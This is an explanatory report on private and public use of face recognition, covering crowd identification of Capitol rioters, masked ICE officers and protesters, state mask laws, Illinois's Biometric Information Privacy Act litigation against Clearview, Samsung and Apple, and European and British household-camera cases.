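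In July 2026, Facewatch was instead preparing to alert police about four seconds after a flagged person entered a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). By late November it was rolling out the software, Facewatch Live, which can send someone's photo to the police without that person's knowledge, according to *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (Big Brother Watch, 2026). This could help staff facing a violent repeat offender, but it could also lead to police questioning someone in Long's position about a packet of cat treats.

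## Naming police officers and protesters from photographs

Some private groups use face recognition to identify people for political reasons, then publish the names or pass them to the government. Since 2021, volunteers have identified US Capitol rioters, activists have named masked immigration officers, and supporters of Israel have named masked protesters. Defenders of wide access to the technology argue that it lets citizens watch the state as closely as it watches them.

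### The case for watching the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin made the best-known version of this argument in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, so the only question was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post, one where the pictures go only to the police and another where anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city because citizens there can check what officials do. He thought privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary people from looking, since the powerful would find ways around them. He also expected people to snoop less if others could see them doing it, much as diners rarely stare at the next table because they might get caught.

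Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who has worn cameras for decades, calls watching from below "sousveillance", after the French word for "under". In a 2003 paper, he and two colleagues described taking wearable cameras into shops that filmed their customers, partly so that staff who objected would have to think about the shop's own cameras. Mann wanted a balance between surveillance and sousveillance.

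Mann's shop visits did not depend on knowing anyone's name. A video of an arrest is also useful evidence even if nobody can identify the officer. Face recognition lets the person filming, or anyone who later sees the video, try to find out the officer's name.

### Volunteers and the Capitol riot

Many of the people who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 filmed themselves. Hundreds of volunteers, some calling themselves Sedition Hunters, went through the footage. They combined videos and social media posts with face recognition software and Google searches, according to an interview with the journalist Ryan Reilly published by KRWG. *Sedition Hunters*, a paper by Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, presents the group as people using the internet to counter extremists who had organised on it.

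A student used open-source face recognition software to sort through 827 videos, and posted about 6,000 faces from them, without names, on a website called Faces of the Riot. Some volunteers used PimEyes to find names. If they had a good picture but no name, they posted the picture on Twitter and asked anyone who recognised the person to contact the FBI, according to RDI, a US pro-democracy group.

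This last habit gave the volunteers' work a check that most crowds lack. The FBI treated a name as a lead and had to find other evidence before charging anyone. In one case an agent ran a suspect's picture through a face search tool and found his girlfriend's Instagram account. Her photos showed him in the grey hat he had worn at the riot, and he later told undercover agents that he had been there. He could still have disputed the identification in court with a lawyer's help.

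The results were worse when people named suspects publicly instead of going to the FBI. In the first days after the riot, Twitter users named a retired Chicago firefighter as the man who had thrown a fire extinguisher at police, though he had been at home in Chicago. He received abuse and threats until the FBI arrested a retired firefighter from Pennsylvania. The Twitter users seem to have relied on a beard and the letters on a hat, so the case is evidence about public naming, not about the accuracy of face recognition. Nobody appears to have counted how often volunteers named the wrong person.

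By August 2021, prosecutors had filed more than 575 federal complaints, and Michigan Public (2021) reported that the FBI had relied on the volunteers' tips "time and time again". It is unknown how many of those tips began with a face search. On 20 January 2025, President Trump pardoned about 1,500 people charged over the riot and shortened the sentences of 14 others. This largely ended the legal consequences for the people the volunteers had helped to identify, but their names remained public.

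### Activists and masked immigration officers

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began routinely covering their faces during arrests in 2025. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, runs ICE List, a website that names them. In *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, Ng describes how Skinner's group tried to identify masked officers. The group took screenshots from videos of arrests and used an image generator to estimate the whole face. Volunteers then searched for the generated face on PimEyes and similar sites. Skinner said the method worked if at least 35% of the face was visible, and that it had identified at least 20 officers.

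The generator fills in a plausible nose, mouth and chin because it cannot recover what the mask hides. The embedding is therefore based partly on invented features, and the search may return people who resemble the generated face. Police in the United States have made a similar mistake. A 2019 Georgetown University study found that departments had run altered photos and even artists' sketches through face recognition.

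Skinner said about 60% of the matches were wrong, so his volunteers check each result before publishing. Migrant Insider reports that they compare it with public databases and social media accounts. Suppose this check keeps every correct match and catches 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, the site would publish 40 right names and three wrong ones, or about one wrong name in 14. The check should reject a match with a dentist, but if the search returns a different ICE officer from the same city, his profile will seem to confirm the match.

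ICE List got most of its names from sources other than face recognition. Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn* quotes a January 2026 count in which nearly 90% of the site's 1,580 pages cited LinkedIn, though some links were dead and others did not support the page's claims. That month Skinner also received a leak of about 4,500 names. By mid-2026 he was telling WIRED that his group's success with face recognition had been "overblown". The site helped identify an officer who allegedly shot and killed a Colombian man in Maine. It asked local people for information, and two who were close to the officer came forward.

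Leaks are a much bigger source of names. In October 2026 the non-profit Distributed Denial of Secrets published 41,191 records of Homeland Security staff and contractors, with job titles, work emails and phone numbers, as Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online*. Masks do not protect against leaks, but a list of employees does not show who was at a particular arrest.

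The US government has blamed another website, ICESpy, in lawsuits. Its creator, the artist Kyle McDonald, built its gallery from LinkedIn profiles about eight years ago. WIRED found just over 700 entries, only 39 of them with "deportation officer" in the title. Visitors tried two face matches in one week of summer 2026, and both failed. McDonald also made a site that identifies Los Angeles police officers, using photos obtained through public records requests, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. That site's gallery is probably much better, because the police department supplied the pictures.

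Officers have reason to fear being named. Skinner publishes no addresses but admits that a name is enough to find one. In Los Angeles, prosecutors accused three women of following an ICE officer home and posting his address on Instagram (CBS News), but following someone home doesn't require face recognition. *Blackburn Sounds Alarm on Leftist Activists Doxxing ICE Agents*, from Senator Blackburn's office, cites an 830% rise in assaults on ICE officers. Most of those assaults presumably happened during arrests and protests, not because someone had published a name. WIRED asked the Justice Department for a concrete example of a protester identifying an officer with ICESpy, and the department did not provide one.

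After a masked ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people asked chatbots to draw the face behind his mask. A name spread alongside the pictures, and it belonged to at least two men who were not officers and had nothing to do with the shooting. One of them owned a shop in another state, and its Facebook page came under attack.

### NesherAI and masked protesters

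Stellar Technologies, a New York startup, developed NesherAI to name people at pro-Palestinian protests. The software relied on thousands of photos scraped from social media, according to Biometric Update. In January 2025 the company boasted online that it had identified a woman at a New York rally although only her eyes were visible between a mask and a headscarf. Her full face, name and employer circulated within days.

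The company does not seem to have published an error rate or explained how it checks a match. Naming someone from the eyes alone is possible but hard. In 2020 NIST drew surgical masks on ordinary photos and found that the best algorithms, which missed 0.3% of matching pairs without masks, missed about 5% with them. Many others missed between 20% and 50%. Algorithms have improved since, but a headscarf and street footage make the task harder than in NIST's test.

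Stellar's founder, Eliyahu Hawila, says the software is meant to identify people who support the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. At best, face recognition can show that a particular person attended a particular march. Somebody then has to decide whether that person supports the attack.

The activist group Betar US said that some people identified with the tool were on a list it gave to the Trump administration, asking it to deport them. Betar also claimed credit for the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student, according to GBH News (2025). Betar's claim may have been a boast, and Khalil could be identified without software because he had negotiated for the protesters under his own name. But the government did use private lists. At a trial in July 2025, a senior Homeland Security official testified that his staff had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them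 named on Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. It is unknown how many names on any of these lists came from a face match. For a foreign student, a correct match could lead to detention and the loss of a visa.

### Whether wide access evens out power

A person named by the crowd has no formal way to appeal. Even the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island gives people on its watchlists an email address and some rules. Somebody wrongly listed as an ICE officer can write to Skinner, who may well correct the page, but nobody can recall the copies. The man in the grey hat had been at the riot, yet he had more recourse than the Chicago firefighter, who had not been there.

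A name is also more useful to someone who has power over the person named. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this objection to Brin in 2008. A policeman who learns a citizen's identity can look up her record, hold her or search her car, while she can do very little with his name. Brin replied that people have always had to struggle to hold the powerful to account, and that they do better by watching elites in return than by trying to stop elites from watching them. The shootings in Minneapolis support Schneier. Journalists published the name of the officer who shot Good within days, but federal officials still kept evidence about her death, and about the later shooting of Alex Pretti, from Minnesota's investigators for nearly half a year, until courts made them hand it over. Betar did not need a court to get officials to act, because the ones it wrote to already wanted to deport protesters.

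The state also has far better tools. ICE's phone app Mobile Fortify compares a face with government databases holding 200 million images, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Illinois and Chicago say in a lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026 (Democracy Now! (2026)). Those databases contain official portraits with names attached, while a volunteer trying to name an officer depends on the officer having posted a selfie.

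Officers have used such information to frighten people who observe them. NPR (2026) collected dozens of accounts of confrontations in which officers photographed activists' faces or number plates, called the activists by name, or led them to their own homes. One woman took the message to be "We can get to you whenever we want to." In July 2026, several observers and EPIC sued the government, alleging that it had used face recognition and other surveillance to punish the observers for watching arrests.

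None of this fully refutes Brin, who would point out that the government has Mobile Fortify whether or not citizens have PimEyes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's spokesperson told Ng that the senator opposes the public's use of face recognition on ICE officers but supports its use by police, which is the arrangement in Brin's first city. Still, making face search available to everyone does not create Brin's second city, because the public still lacks the government's gallery, records and power to arrest. So far, citizens seem to have gained more from filming officers, as Mann proposed, than from matching their faces.

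### Laws on masks and on naming officers

In June 2025 Blackburn introduced the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, which would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or immigration operation. Federal law already forbids publishing an officer's home address or phone number in order to threaten him, so the main change would be to add names. Democrats proposed the VISIBLE Act, which would instead require immigration officers to identify themselves clearly. Neither bill seems to have passed, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

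The argument for Blackburn's bill is that publishing an officer's name can be the first step in an attack, and that free speech does not include helping criminals escape. Opponents can reply that the First Amendment generally allows people to publish true information about what officials do on duty, and that a prosecutor might treat almost any criticism of a raid as evidence of intent to obstruct it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology would rather let people have their personal details deleted by the companies that sell them. This would protect officers at home without hiding who made an arrest, and would help protesters too.

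Protesters can make their own free speech argument, that people speak more freely when they are anonymous. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in November 2026 over grand jury subpoenas that it says the government used to unmask anonymous critics of ICE online, according to Common Dreams' *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (2026). But the First Amendment restrains the government, not a startup like Stellar, and Stellar could claim the amendment's protection for the names it publishes. Legislators could not easily ban NesherAI's publications and permit ICE List's on political grounds. They could treat officials on duty differently from private people at a march, which seems a better distinction.

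States and cities have meanwhile tried to take the masks off. The federal government has sued to stop them.

| Place | Rule for federal officers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| California | No masks, visible identification | Permanently blocked, November 2026 |
| New York | No masks, visible identification | Blocked while the case continues, August 2026 |
| Virginia | No masks | Blocked while the case continues |
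| New Jersey | No masks | State asked the court to dismiss the federal lawsuit, August 2026 |
| Denver | No masks, visible identification | Federal government sued, October 2026 |

The government's strongest argument has been the Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. In February 2026 a judge blocked California's mask ban because it covered federal and local officers but exempted the state's own. She also found that federal officers "can perform their federal functions without wearing masks" (ABA Journal, *Judge blocks California’s ban on federal agents wearing face masks*). Her ruling seemed to leave room for a law that covered all officers equally. But in October an appeals court blocked the identification rule on the broader ground that a state probably may not directly regulate federal law enforcement (McMorris, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement*). In November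 a federal judge permanently barred California from enforcing the mask ban against federal agents (Phillips, 2026, *Federal judge bars California from enforcing mask ban against federal agents*). A judge used similar reasoning in New York (Associated Press, 2026, *N.Y. can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings, judge rules*). On this reasoning, only Congress or the federal government itself can make federal officers identify themselves.

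A visible badge number would remove much of the reason to search for officers' faces. Someone mistreated by a masked officer could put the number in a complaint or give it to a lawyer, but a stranger could not search for it on PimEyes or use it to find the officer's home address. It might also help people spot impostors, if they could call someone to check the number. The FBI has warned that criminals posing as ICE officers have committed robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The number would be of little use, though, if the agency refused to investigate the complaint or to tell a court whose number it was.

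## Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, when hardly anyone could search for a stranger's face. It is probably still the American law that face recognition companies fear most, because a person can sue for a fixed sum if a business collects her face data without written consent. Ring and Google leave face recognition off on their doorbells in Illinois, and a lawsuit there made one company stop selling face searches to most private customers across the United States. The Act's wording also covers a householder who runs free face recognition software, though legislators almost certainly did not have such users in mind.

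### What counts as a scan of face geometry

The Illinois General Assembly wrote the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) mainly with fingerprints in mind. Its opening findings mention companies testing finger scans at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Someone whose social security number leaks can get a new one, but nobody can replace a fingerprint or a face.

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", meaning retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects information based on these identifiers that is used to identify a person. It excludes photographs, because otherwise a photographer might need written permission from everyone in the background of a picture. A shop in Illinois can therefore film a customer without her consent, and its duties under the Act begin only when software turns her face into a template.

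The Act excludes photographs and also information "derived from" excluded items, so a company can argue that the law does not cover a template computed from a photograph. The face search company Clearview AI argued in court that BIPA does not regulate photographs, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. The obvious reply is that the template is itself a scan of face geometry, whatever the software scanned to make it. Otherwise the Act would cover very little face recognition, since nearly every system starts with a photograph or a video frame.

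The word "geometry" is a bigger problem. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action Because An AI-Powered Porn Filter Does* (2024) explains that in 2008, face recognition software measured landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Modern neural networks don't record such measurements. For example, none of the 512 numbers in an ArcFace embedding is the width of a nose. The judge in a case against Facebook left it to a jury to decide whether such software scans face geometry, but Facebook settled before a jury decided. If a company convinced a court that it doesn't, most modern face recognition could fall outside the Act, even though embeddings identify people far better than the old measurements did. Illinois could prevent this by adding a few words to the definition.

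### Consent before the scan

Before collecting someone's face data, a private entity must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. She must then sign a written release, on paper or electronically. The entity must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the entity, whichever comes first. It can disclose the data only with her consent or in a few other situations, such as under a warrant. It must not sell the data, even with her consent, or otherwise profit from it.

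An employer can meet most of these duties with one form, but a shop with a watchlist would need a signature from every customer before the camera scanned them. In practice, the Act nearly forbids businesses to scan strangers. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB1511* (2023) would have relaxed the consent rules for scans meant to prevent theft, trespass or violence, but the current Act contains no such exception.

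The definition of a private entity includes "any individual". A man who uses Frigate to recognise visitors would therefore have to publish a retention policy and get visitors' signatures before they reached his door. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3319*, would have limited the Act to employers of more than five people, excluding nearly every householder and many small shops. That limit is not in the current text either.

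The act exempts state and local government agencies, their contractors when working for them, and many financial institutions. In this respect Illinois resembles the first of David Brin's two cities, where the police can look through the cameras but the public can't.

A person can claim $1,000 from a private entity that negligently violates her rights, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. If her actual losses are higher, she can claim those instead. If she wins, the court can also order the entity to pay her legal fees and stop the violation.

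### From one fingerprint to $17 billion

These sums mattered little until the courts decided who could claim them. In 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court heard a case against an amusement park that had taken a season ticket holder's fingerprint. It ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The ruling made the Act usable, because people whose faces have been scanned can rarely show that they lost money.

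In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and Illinois users over the face templates it used to suggest photo tags. The cost of breaking one state's law probably influenced Facebook's decision to shut down its face recognition system worldwide that November, though the company gave other reasons. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) also lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap.

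A 2023 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court greatly increased the damages that companies could owe. Latrina Cothron, who worked for the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to use its computers. White Castle argued that her claim arose at the first scan, which would have made her lawsuit years too late. The court ruled that a new claim arose with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion as a result.

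The judges did not order the company to pay for each scan. They said that courts could award less, acknowledged the fear of "annihilative liability", and asked the legislature to make its intention clear. But lawyers could now threaten a company with damages for every scan, which gave it a strong reason to settle.

In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person in the same way now commits only one violation, for which the person can recover damages at most once. *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026) applied the amendment to pending cases. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but his maximum for those scans is now $5,000. The amendment limits damages for disclosure separately, and seems to allow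 another recovery for each recipient of the data.

Clay and two other workers argued that reducing thousands of violations to one changed their rights and so should not affect lawsuits they had already filed. Chief Judge Brennan of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, replied that the amendment changed only the remedy. Illinois courts generally apply such changes to pending cases. The decision does not bind state courts, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect it to lower settlements.

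Lawyers still have good reason to bring these cases. One of the other workers, Brandon Willis, wants to represent more than 2,800 people. With one recovery of $5,000 each, they would claim $14 million, far below the billions at stake before but enough to pay for a lawsuit. In October 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that a class action for potentially thousands of truck drivers could go ahead against Union Pacific.

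### What businesses object to

Businesses complain that they face enormous claims when nobody has suffered actual harm, according to Mondaq's *A Significant Win for Illinois Businesses*. The fingerprint cases show why. A driver who presses his finger on a scanner every morning knows that it is reading his fingerprint, and his employer may have done nothing worse than fail to give him a form. A $7.5 million bill for that is absurd. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups urged the Seventh Circuit to apply the 2024 limit to pending cases.

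The complaint is weaker for faces. A camera can scan a shopper's face without her touching anything, so without a written notice she may never learn that it happened. The harm may also come years later, after a leak, or from a stalker, and she may never learn how he found her. If she had to prove a loss, most companies could ignore the Act. Fixed damages give them a reason to ask for consent first, and the 2024 amendment removed the most extreme awards.

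The amendment does not protect a company with millions of users. Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit* describes a class action over Apple's Photos app on behalf of about 6.5 million people in Illinois. At $5,000 each, the claim comes to $32.5 billion, even though no user could recover twice for repeated scans. A judge seems unlikely to award that much, since courts treat damages under the Act as discretionary, but the risk gives Apple a strong reason to settle.

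The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5635* (2024) would have given companies 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue, and given people only one year to bring a claim. These changes are not in the current Act. The correction period makes sense for an employer that forgot a form, but it would have let a company that secretly scanned strangers carry on until somebody noticed, and after a year many of its victims could no longer have sued.

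### How Clearview lost its private customers

Like PimEyes, Clearview sold face searches of the public web, but only to customers it chose. The New York Times revealed its work in January 2020. Its early customers included private companies, and people later sued the department store chain Macy's as one of them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reports that wealthy individuals also had access.

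In May 2020 the ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers sued Clearview in Chicago under BIPA. Many of these people have a particular reason to fear being found. Clearview replied that the First Amendment protected its right to analyse public photographs. The ACLU argued that taking a faceprint is conduct, not speech, and compared it to extracting somebody's DNA profile from a water bottle.

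The trial judge let the case proceed in August 2021. A lawyer quoted by the ACLU of Illinois said the ruling showed that lawmakers could protect privacy "without running afoul of the First Amendment", but the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Clearview's argument isn't frivolous, since journalists also draw conclusions about people from public pictures, but they don't need templates of billions of faces to do it.

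The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) put the settlement into effect. It permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, with two exceptions. Clearview may sell to buyers whom BIPA exempts, such as certain banks, or to anyone if it follows the Act's consent rules. The second exception would require written releases from the people in its database, who are far too numerous to ask. For five years, until 11 May 2027, Clearview also may not sell to any private buyer in Illinois, exempt or not, or to the state's own police.

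The ban on private sales seems to have worked, and is the clearest case of BIPA closing a private market. Hamilton wrote in July 2026 that Clearview's only customers since the settlement had been government agencies and their contractors. The Illinois law therefore prevents a man in Ohio from buying a Clearview search to identify a woman on a train.

The settlement applies only to Clearview, though, so the man in Ohio can still use PimEyes. Clearview also kept its database, which it claimed held more than 10 billion faceprints at the time of the settlement. The ACLU had asked the court to make the company delete faceprints taken from Illinois residents without consent. Instead, residents can submit a photo to have their faces blocked from search results, and Clearview agreed to spend $50,000 advertising this option, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies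 With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*. The ban could also end if the law changed to allow private sales, so a new exemption for theft prevention might let shops buy Clearview searches again.

Lawyers in a separate class action tried to get money for the people in the database. The mediator said Clearview could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars, let alone hundreds. The two sides agreed on a payment tied to 23% of the company's value, or about $51.75 million at a valuation from January 2024. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the payment, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

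Two class members objected that the settlement would pay the class more if Clearview expanded the business the class was suing over. The Seventh Circuit did not think this ruled out the settlement, but in July 2026 it cancelled the approval and sent the case back because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. More than six years after the Times article, these plaintiffs had no settlement. The ACLU had got its ban in under two years by seeking limits on Clearview's conduct rather than money the company did not have.

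### Who possesses a faceprint on a phone

Clearview kept its templates on its own computers, so it plainly possessed them. Many phones compute and store templates without sending them to a company. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether BIPA applied to the maker of such a phone.

Samsung's Gallery app looks for faces in saved photos, makes a template of each face and groups pictures of the same person. Users said they could not switch this off, and that Samsung therefore controlled the data. The court rejected their claim in a decision reproduced in FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*. It reasoned that a company possesses or collects face data only if it has some control over the data, and that control over the software is not enough.

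The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, an optical device that projects a scene onto paper so that an artist can trace it. The device's maker does not control the portraits that an artist draws with it. The plaintiffs had not alleged that templates were stored anywhere except on their own devices, or that Samsung could read or change them. They pointed to Samsung's privacy policy, which said that the company "may collect" biometric data, but the court wanted facts about this app. The court acknowledged that users know much less than Samsung about how the software works, but still put the burden on them.

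Apple's Photos app does something similar, but it also copies faceprints to Apple's servers so that a user's devices can share them. Apple says it cannot read these copies because they are encrypted. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Nancy Rosenstengel, ruled that Apple controls the copies anyway. She considered it enough that Apple could lock, move or delete the data.

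The judge left it to a trial to decide whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on phones, and whether those faceprints are scans of face geometry. Apple does not dispute that it never obtained written consent. The judge removed from the case one group of users whose claim concerned only cropped pictures of faces.

The two rulings are compatible, because the Samsung users could not show that their templates had left their phones. Rosenstengel's reading of "control" also seems reasonable, since a company that can delete someone's data has power over it. But the ruling could discourage encrypted backups, which protect users better than backups a company can read. A company is safest with no access to the data, and Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises businesses to consider designs that give them none.

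Such designs protect the device's owner more than the people in the pictures. The Samsung decision describes users photographing "friends, family, and other passersby". If Samsung doesn't collect those people's face data, the phone's owner presumably does, and the owner is an individual whom the Act covers. The court did not say this, and few judges would want to require every phone owner in Illinois to get signed releases from friends. A woman whose face data is on a friend's phone may therefore have nobody she can realistically sue. The Apple case may not help her either, because Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) describes the class as iPhone users.

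Ring's Familiar Faces would still be risky in Illinois, since Amazon keeps each household's library of faces on its own servers. Google could make a better argument for its newer Nest cameras, which store faces in the camera, if it can show that it has no access to that data. Frigate's developers would have the strongest defence, because they only supply the software.

### One company or 150 householders

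Suppose a courier makes 150 stops a day, each with a camera that recognises faces. The cameras scan his face the same number of times whether a company runs them all and keeps the templates on its servers, or 150 householders have each installed free software on a computer at home.

| | One company | 150 householders |
|---|---|---|
| Most he could claim for the scans | $1,000, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless | $150,000, or $750,000 |
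| How he learns of the scanning | Product pages, news reports, other couriers | A householder tells him |
| What a lawyer could gain | Fees from a claim shared by thousands of couriers | Fees from one small claim at a time |
| What one court order could stop | Scanning at every door | Scanning at one door |

In theory, the householders together owe him far more than the company does. The 2024 amendment limits him to one recovery from a company that scans him repeatedly in the same way, but each householder is a separate private entity and owes a separate sum. If he worked 250 days a year, the company would scan him 37,500 times and still owe him no more than one householder would.

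In practice he would probably get nothing from the householders, because he would have to find them first. From the street, a camera connected to Frigate looks like any other camera, and filming him is legal. The illegal part happens on a computer inside the house. He can't get a court to order an inspection of that computer until he has sued somebody, and the Samsung ruling shows that a federal court will dismiss a complaint that only guesses at where the data is. State courts have their own rules, but he would still need some reason to suspect that particular house.

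Suppose the courier finds three of the 150 because their owners greet him by name through the doorbell. Each case might be worth $1,000, and a lawyer's first few letters could easily cost more than that. The Act lets the winner recover legal fees, but that helps only if the householder can pay them. 10,000 couriers could share the cost of a single case against the company, which would be worth at least $10 million if they proved negligence.

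A court can sometimes let one plaintiff sue a group of defendants together. Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers in the Clearview class action proposed suing Clearview's customers this way. But Clearview knew who its customers were, while Frigate's developers have no list of people who turned on face recognition at home.

A judge might also hesitate to enforce the Act against a family. The householder could point out that the legislators' findings discuss businesses and security screening, and that the Samsung court considered personal photo albums far from the Act's main purpose. The courier could reply that "any individual" includes householders. There seems to be no reported case of a householder having to pay under BIPA for using face recognition on a home camera.

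The Act may still help people who already know who is scanning their faces. If a man boasts that his camera logs every visit by his neighbour's boyfriend, the boyfriend can ask a court to order the man to stop and to delete the face template. A woman who discovers that a former partner has been searching footage for her face could do the same, though a protective order might be quicker.

Shops are easier to sue than householders, because a shop has a public address, serves many customers and usually has insurance or other assets. If a shop posts a sign warning that it scans faces, customers also learn whom they could sue. The Act therefore affects most businesses that keep watchlists, even small ones, but has little effect on a private person who uses the software quietly.

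### PimEyes and the limits of an Illinois court

Like the company in the courier's first case, PimEyes keeps its templates under central control and offers a service that anyone can test, but it is abroad. Someone sued it under BIPA in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*, but no ruling seems to be public.

The plaintiff would first have to show that an Illinois court has jurisdiction, which depends on the company's ties to the state. A case can fail on this point before the court considers face recognition. In 2021 a judge dismissed a claim that Clarifai, an American AI company, had taken face data from the dating site OkCupid without consent. The revenue at issue was seven cents, according to Privacy World's *Seven Cents in Website Revenue Just Doesn't Cut It* (2021). Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class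 Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time* reports that a Canadian company also escaped a BIPA claim over an app that turned faces into cartoons, even though the plaintiffs were Illinois residents who had used it.

Clearview made the same kind of argument and lost. PimEyes might lose too if many people in Illinois pay for subscriptions. The company claims to offer no service in Illinois, but the Cook County State's Attorney used the site from there and said that this might violate BIPA. The office still told residents to protect themselves by opting out, which suggests that it did not expect a quick remedy from the courts.

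Even if the plaintiff won, she would still have to collect the money. PimEyes's owner registered his company in Dubai, and an Illinois court cannot seize a bank account there, so she would need a court in Dubai to enforce the judgment. That process could easily cost more than $5,000. PimEyes could also ignore an order to delete her template, much as it ignored the Hamburg data protection authority. Clearview had to take its Illinois case seriously because its offices, investors and customers were in the United States.

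A foreign website still depends on other companies to take its customers' payments and keep it online, and some of those companies are probably American. But a card company that processes a PimEyes subscription never controls anyone's face data, so BIPA's rules on possession and collection would not apply to it.

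## European, British and Texas law on private face recognition

Illinois probably covered householders by accident, in a law written for businesses, whereas European lawmakers considered private people and exempted part of what they do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after Brexit. The GDPR sets rules for anyone who records or analyses information about an identifiable person, but exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who keeps friends' birthdays in a phone therefore doesn't need a privacy policy. Whether the exemption covers a camera above the front door depends largely on where the camera points.

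### The Ryneš case and the household exemption

František Ryneš, a Czech householder, put up a camera after unknown attackers repeatedly broke the windows of his family's home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. One night in October 2007 somebody shot out a window with a catapult, and the recording helped police identify two suspects. One of them complained that Ryneš had filmed him on a public path without his consent, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš.

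The case went to the EU's highest court, which summarised its ruling in a press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014). The judges held that the exemption must be read narrowly and does not apply to a camera that covers "even partially, a public space", in the words quoted by Courthouse News. The ruling interpreted an older directive, but the GDPR contains the same exemption.

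The ruling did not make Ryneš's camera illegal. The judges pointed out that people may process data without consent when they need to protect a legitimate interest, such as their family's safety, and left the Czech court to weigh that interest. This seems sensible, because it lets a victim of repeated attacks film the path but holds him accountable for how he uses the footage.

Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, thought the ruling might apply to more than fixed cameras. If so, someone who walks through a city wearing always-on camera glasses could lose the exemption too. It is less clear whether a man who takes one photo of a stranger on a train would lose it, since he isn't monitoring a place. He probably would if he published her name, because in an earlier case, *Lindqvist*, the same court refused the exemption to a church volunteer who had put colleagues' details on a website.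 A European TikTok account that named strangers would therefore have to follow the GDPR, but a stalker who searched for a face and told nobody might not have to.

### Fairhurst v Woodard

In April 2019 thieves stole a camera pointed at Jon Woodard's car in Thame, England. Woodard believed they had come for the car. He replaced the camera and put another on a neighbour's wall, facing a shared driveway. He also had a Ring doorbell. When another neighbour, Mary Fairhurst, objected, he told her the driveway camera was a dummy, though it worked. He then sent her two pictures of herself standing by his car and falsely said he had reported them to the police as suspicious. She moved out and sued him.

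In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a County Court case, Judge Melissa Clarke assessed each device separately. She accepted the doorbell's video because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, and Woodard had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. She found the driveway camera unlawful because it pointed at Fairhurst's gate, garden and parking spaces, and Woodard could have used one that focused on his own car.

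The judge also found that recording sound was unlawful, including by the doorbell. In a test at another house, a Ring doorbell reliably picked up speech from 68 feet (about 21 metres) away. People that far from Woodard's door might not know the device was there, and he could have deterred thieves without recording conversations.

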